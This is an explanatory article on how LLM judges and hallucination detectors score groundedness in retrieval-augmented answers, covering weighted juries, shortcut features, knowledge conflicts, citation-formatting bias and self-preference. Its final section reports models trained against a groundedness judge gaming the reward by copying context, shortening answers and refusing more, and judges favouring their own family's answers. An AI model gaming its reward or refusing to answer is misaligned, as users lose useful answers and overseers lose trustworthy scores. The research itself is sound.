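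For each judge, the method trains a separate classifier, built from decision trees, on properties of the question, context and answer, such as length, readability, number of named entities and topic. The training label is "good" if the judge's score was close enough to a human score and "bad" otherwise. For a new answer, the method selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability. Suppose three selected judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and give scores of 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 3. Their weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the final score is 2.5.

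Li and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare how evaluator scores and human scores rank RAG answers by groundedness. They averaged the figures over ten random splits of the data.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Jury chosen for each answer | 0.68 |
| All ten judges, with fixed weights fitted to human scores | 0.65 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| All ten judges, plain average | 0.58 |

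Most of the gain over a plain average comes from learning weights, and choosing a jury for each answer adds 0.03. The advantage may come partly from avoiding weak judges on difficult answers. All the judges did worse on long answers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash declined most because it often gave the top score to ungrounded text. The method rarely chose it for those answers. Long answers remained hard for the jury as well.

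The classifiers need human scores for training, and the test answers came from the same datasets as the training data. When Li and colleagues held out whole domains, only some of the learned patterns carried over. A higher Kendall's tau also doesn't mean the jury's scores are calibrated. Adjusting the judges' scores to match the human scale reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

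## What kinds of error do learned judges make?

Correcting an average doesn't show which answers a judge gets wrong. Some errors come from the judge's design or training, such as a truncated context, a minimum taken over many tokens, or mistakes copied from a teacher model. Many more depend on the answers and documents the judge receives.

### Unfamiliar material

If a table gives a company's revenue as $4.1 million in one year and $4.6 million in the next, and an answer says that revenue rose by $0.5 million, a judge has to find both figures and subtract to check the answer. A judge trained only on prose hasn't been trained to do this. Luna's AUROC on finance answers was 0.82 when its training data included finance and 0.64 when it didn't.

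At the lower figure, Luna no longer outperformed a general model. On the same finance answers, Belyi and colleagues measured 0.67 for a single GPT-3.5 prompt and 0.74 for ChainPoll. Customer support mostly involves ordinary text, and leaving it out of training lowered Luna's AUROC there only from 0.76 to 0.74.

Luna was also trained only on answers to questions, and it did hardly better than random flagging on a new task, RAGTruth's restaurant descriptions. Its published precision of 64.9% and recall of 91.2% imply that it flagged about 91% of the hallucinated descriptions and 89% of the grounded ones. Belyi and colleagues used one threshold for all three of RAGTruth's tasks, so a separate threshold for the descriptions might have helped.

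There is little evidence on languages other than English. ARES's judges transferred poorly from English to other languages. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that LLM evaluators do worse in languages with little training text. Neither result shows how much accuracy a groundedness judge loses, so a company working in Icelandic, for example, needs its own Icelandic labels.

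### Shortcuts in the data

A detector can score well on a benchmark by learning a feature that merely tends to accompany hallucinations. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues found this in detectors that read a language model's internal states while it answers (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025). One of them, ReDeEP, measures how strongly the parts of the model that copy text attend to the context, and how much the model's stored knowledge changes its predictions. Weak attention and a large change together suggest a hallucination.

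The researchers compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every restaurant description and passes everything else. The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth answers written by Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | All tasks | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Task rule | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ReDeEP barely beats the rule overall, and on data-to-text it does worse than chance. About 86% of this model's data-to-text answers, which describe restaurants, contain a hallucination, compared with roughly half of its other answers, so a detector can score respectably just by recognising the task. The task is easy to recognise because its prompts contain data in JSON, a structured text format. A simple linear classifier identified these prompts from the model's internal states without error.

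Such shortcuts don't work on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to SQuAD questions, where their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. Simple classifiers did about as badly as the elaborate methods. In a separate test on Dolly, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with those tuned on RAGTruth.

Judges that read only text are exposed to the same shortcut, since the JSON is in their input. Planted errors give them another shortcut. Chen and colleagues mapped answers into two dimensions using an entailment model's vectors. HaluEval's planted hallucinations clustered apart from the correct answers, while the natural hallucinations in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the correct answers. This helps explain why their fine-tuned Mistral was almost perfect on HaluEval but much weaker on the other two datasets.

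The near-random results apply less to LettuceDetect and HHEM, which also lose accuracy outside RAGTruth but stay above chance. Comparing an answer with a document probably transfers better than reading one model's internal states.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing every detector against a naive rule and on a dataset that wasn't used to tune the detector. For a text judge, a developer could also delete the context and rerun the test. If the judge still separates hallucinated answers from grounded ones, it must be relying partly on how the answers are written.

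### Outside knowledge

LLM judges have learned many facts that aren't in the context, and they can label a true statement as supported when the context doesn't support it. FaithJudge, for example, passed more than half of the summaries whose worst error was an addition supported by general knowledge.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how LLM judges respond when the supplied text conflicts with their knowledge. They asked 13 judges to mark candidate answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that follows the reference should then accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Buffon".

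The table shows accuracy on science questions with randomly chosen replacements. Half of the candidates match the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The most common mistake was rejecting an answer that matched the replaced reference. But that mistake alone can't explain Llama's 36.2%. Even if Llama rejected every matching answer, it must also have accepted at least 28% of the factually correct answers that contradicted the reference.

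The judges did understand the task, since their accuracy hardly changed when the replacement matched the answer they would have given themselves. Step-by-step prompting, worked examples, more detailed instructions and a larger model all failed to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues therefore call it a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their own results for GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen suggest that newer models can largely avoid it.

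The experiment used short reference answers and no retrieved documents, so it is only an approximate test of groundedness. Random replacements are more absurd than the content of most real documents. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o scored 77.1% on the science questions, compared with 49.8% with random ones. The closest case in RAG is a context that contradicts common knowledge, such as a new company rule that differs from usual practice. A judge that relies on its training rather than the context could fail an answer that states the rule correctly and pass one that describes the usual practice.

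Some judges err in the other direction and reject anything the context doesn't state explicitly. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studied answers to questions that the context covers only in part. Ragas, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as its model, scored all 20 hand-labelled answers below 1, including five that the study's author considered clean. No score threshold separated those five from the rest. Ragas had counted advice, sums based on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Advice may well be ungrounded under a strict definition, but a correct sum follows from the context, and admitting ignorance makes no claim about the subject.

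### Small slips in numbers, names and scope

In a RAGTruth example cited in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the number of alleged attackers killed is three in the source but four in the answer. Almost everything else in the sentence matches the source, so a judge that gives weight to overall similarity will tend to pass it. Such a judge will also tend to pass an answer that changes one name, or that turns free postage within the UK into free postage worldwide. The later revision of RAGTruth showed that people overlook these errors too.

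A judge's prompt heavily affects how often it misses an isolated error. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark of answers about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in which a response fails if a single claim lacks support. The researchers tested seven prompts for each of three judges on about 400 responses with human labels. The table compares a prompt for one verdict on the whole response with a prompt for verdicts on its parts.

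| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed: whole | Ungrounded responses passed: parts | Grounded responses failed: whole | Grounded responses failed: parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 21% | 7% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 65% | 1% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 79% | 4% | 10% |

With the simpler prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini passed nearly every response that contained an unsupported claim. Their accuracy was still above 80% because most of the responses were grounded. All three judges caught more errors when they looked at parts of the response, but they also raised more false alarms. Claude improved by far the most, but it also rejected more than a fifth of the grounded responses.

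These models are from 2024, and the test set had only about 60 ungrounded responses. Jacovi and colleagues also don't sort the missed errors by type, so their figures can't show whether the models most often miss errors in numbers, names or scope.

### Citation-like formatting

A RAG answer often comes with source titles, citation markers or quoted snippets. These can help a reader check the answer, but they can also make a judge treat it as better supported than it is. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) introduce TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark that measures this effect, in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. The judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

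One part of the benchmark compares two answers with the same content, one of which has citation-like formatting added, so the right verdict is a tie. On HotpotQA questions, which require several facts, GPT-5.5 chose the formatted answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length didn't explain the effect. Source labels alone had a strong influence, and the judges' written reasons often described the formatted answer as more verifiable.

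Zhao and colleagues then added increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and judge only the substance. The strictest instructions removed the preference for formatting. To find out what else these instructions removed, the researchers used 100 pairs of answers in which both reach the correct conclusion but the formatted one leaves out a necessary step. For 91 of the pairs, two annotators agreed that the unformatted answer was better.

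With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the better answer every time, according to the published losses. Formatting therefore had a large effect when the answers were equally good but none when one was clearly more complete. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose the better answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and they called the other pairs ties. With the strictest prompt, a stress test that pushes judges towards ties, the figures fell to between 2% and 15% for the three judges. However, judges were already missing better answers with the more realistic correctness-first prompt.

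When one answer had an incorrect conclusion, the judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time. An operator who tested the judges only on obvious mistakes would therefore not notice that they no longer made finer distinctions.

Removing the formatting before the comparison worked better than telling the judge to ignore it. The method, TRACE, uses a first call to the model to rewrite each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support. A second call compares the records. With TRACE, the three judges chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of the pairs. It costs more than five times as much as a single call, about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The first call also does some of the judging, because it identifies missing steps, so the gain can't be credited to removing the formatting alone.

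TraceJudgeBench compares pairs of answers for overall quality. A judge that checks one answer against its context may be less affected by source labels, but varying those labels is an obvious test.

### A judge's own model family

Companies often use models from one provider both to write answers and to judge them, which raises the question of whether the judge is lenient towards its relatives. A higher score for its own answers doesn't prove this, because those answers may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two explanations using human ratings. They had nine models answer 596 prompts and judge one another's answers, and fitted an equation that can be simplified to

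judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own + f × family

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. Each is 0 otherwise. If g is 0.02, the judge scores its own answers 0.02 higher than equally good answers from unrelated models.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers across six qualities, including helpfulness and completeness, and the GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from their own model families. The effects were small, at about 0.02, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the choice of judge could decide which of them came first.

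Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down sharply on faithfulness. Human raters saw little difference in faithfulness between the models. The bias can therefore go in either direction, so an operator can't assume that a judge will favour answers from its own model family.

Jacovi and colleagues report that their three judges scored their own models' groundedness 3.23% higher on average. In a rough check using their published scores, this advantage shrinks to about 1.3 percentage points after adjusting for each judge's overall leniency and each answering model's performance with all three judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro shows no advantage. The judges differed much more in leniency. Across the same nine models, Gemini passed 84% of responses on average and GPT-4o passed 68%.

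Results from other kinds of judging are mixed on whether judges favor their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's medical answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges ranked them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no measurable family preference for any of three answering models after correcting for human scores.

The wording of the task may explain part of the difference. Chen, Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate passages written by people or by models. When asked about general quality, both gave significantly higher ratings to model-written text. When they were asked whether a passage was suitable for answering a particular question, GPT-3.5's preference was no longer significant. Llama 2's preference remained, and it grew on one of the two datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion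 that models show no significant self-preference in RAG settings.

A second judge from another model family is a cheap safeguard against family bias, though the two may disagree for other reasons. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged the answers. On 80 answers, its faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with a second judge's. GPT-5.1's scores were slightly higher on average, but without human labels we can't tell which judge was right.

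### Answers trained or selected for a high score

A groundedness score measures only whether an answer's claims are supported, so the easiest way to raise it is to claim less. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but useless.

To guard against this, their leaderboard separately checks whether the response deals with the request. A response fails if all three judges find that it doesn't. This check lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The filter is weak because the best judge reached a macro-F1 of only 61% on this task, and a response passes if even one judge accepts it.

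Optimisation makes the problem much worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained language models with a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck judge accepted. Copied sentences are nearly always supported. In RAGTruth's human labels, 1.9% of the sentences that models copied from the context lack support, compared with 12.2% of those they wrote themselves. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c the share of copied sentences with support and s_a the same share for the model's own sentences, the reward is

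R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With RAGTruth's figures, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the reward from 0.92 to 0.95, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They also tried two common defences, a KL penalty that keeps the trained model's word choices close to the original's and a reward deduction for copying. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. "Empty" sentences are those the judge accepts on the basis of the question alone, and the last column shows how many of the expected facts an answer contains.

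| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO produced answers that scored almost perfectly on groundedness but were short, mostly copied, and missing much of what the user needed. Each defence replaced one shortcut with another. The KL penalty more than doubled refusals, and the model trained with the copying penalty refused to answer most questions.

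This bias appears even without training. When an untrained model gave several answers to the same question, those that contained more copied text tended to earn a higher reward, for every model and dataset in the study. A system that generates a few answers and shows the user the one with the best groundedness score will therefore also favour copied text.

Pham and colleagues propose a remedy that they call Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

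1. Less than half of it consists of word-for-word matches with the context, counting only runs of at least five words.
2. The judge doesn't accept it on the basis of the question alone.
3. The judge gives it a support probability p above 0.5 when it has the context.

The credit is then 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, so a sentence with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.26 and one with 0.9 gets 0.85. Training compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for that question. In ordinary GRPO, every sentence receives the reward for its whole answer, so a copied sentence gets credit for the sentences around it.

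Across four models and five datasets, the method reduced the unsupported share of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training. The answers also contained 46% more supported sentences of the model's own. Human annotators also found a drop for Llama-3.1-8B, from 33.2% of its sentences unsupported before training to 24.8% after.

Choosing between the two methods by groundedness reward alone would favor the one with less complete answers. On average, GRPO with a KL penalty earned a higher reward than the new method (92.7% versus 90.6%), but its answers covered less of the reference answer's content (42.0% versus 46.8%). The untrained model's answers covered 45.0%.

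A groundedness signal can still be useful in training when it isn't the whole objective. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) used an estimate of hallucination risk to adjust the reward while also training the system on its task. The share of RAGTruth answers with unsupported claims was up to 10.7 percentage points lower than with an earlier method, and task scores also improved.

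Authored-Sentence Credit rewards supported sentences but gives no credit for declining to answer. The trained models refused less often than the originals, even when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, a judge preferred the original model's refusal.
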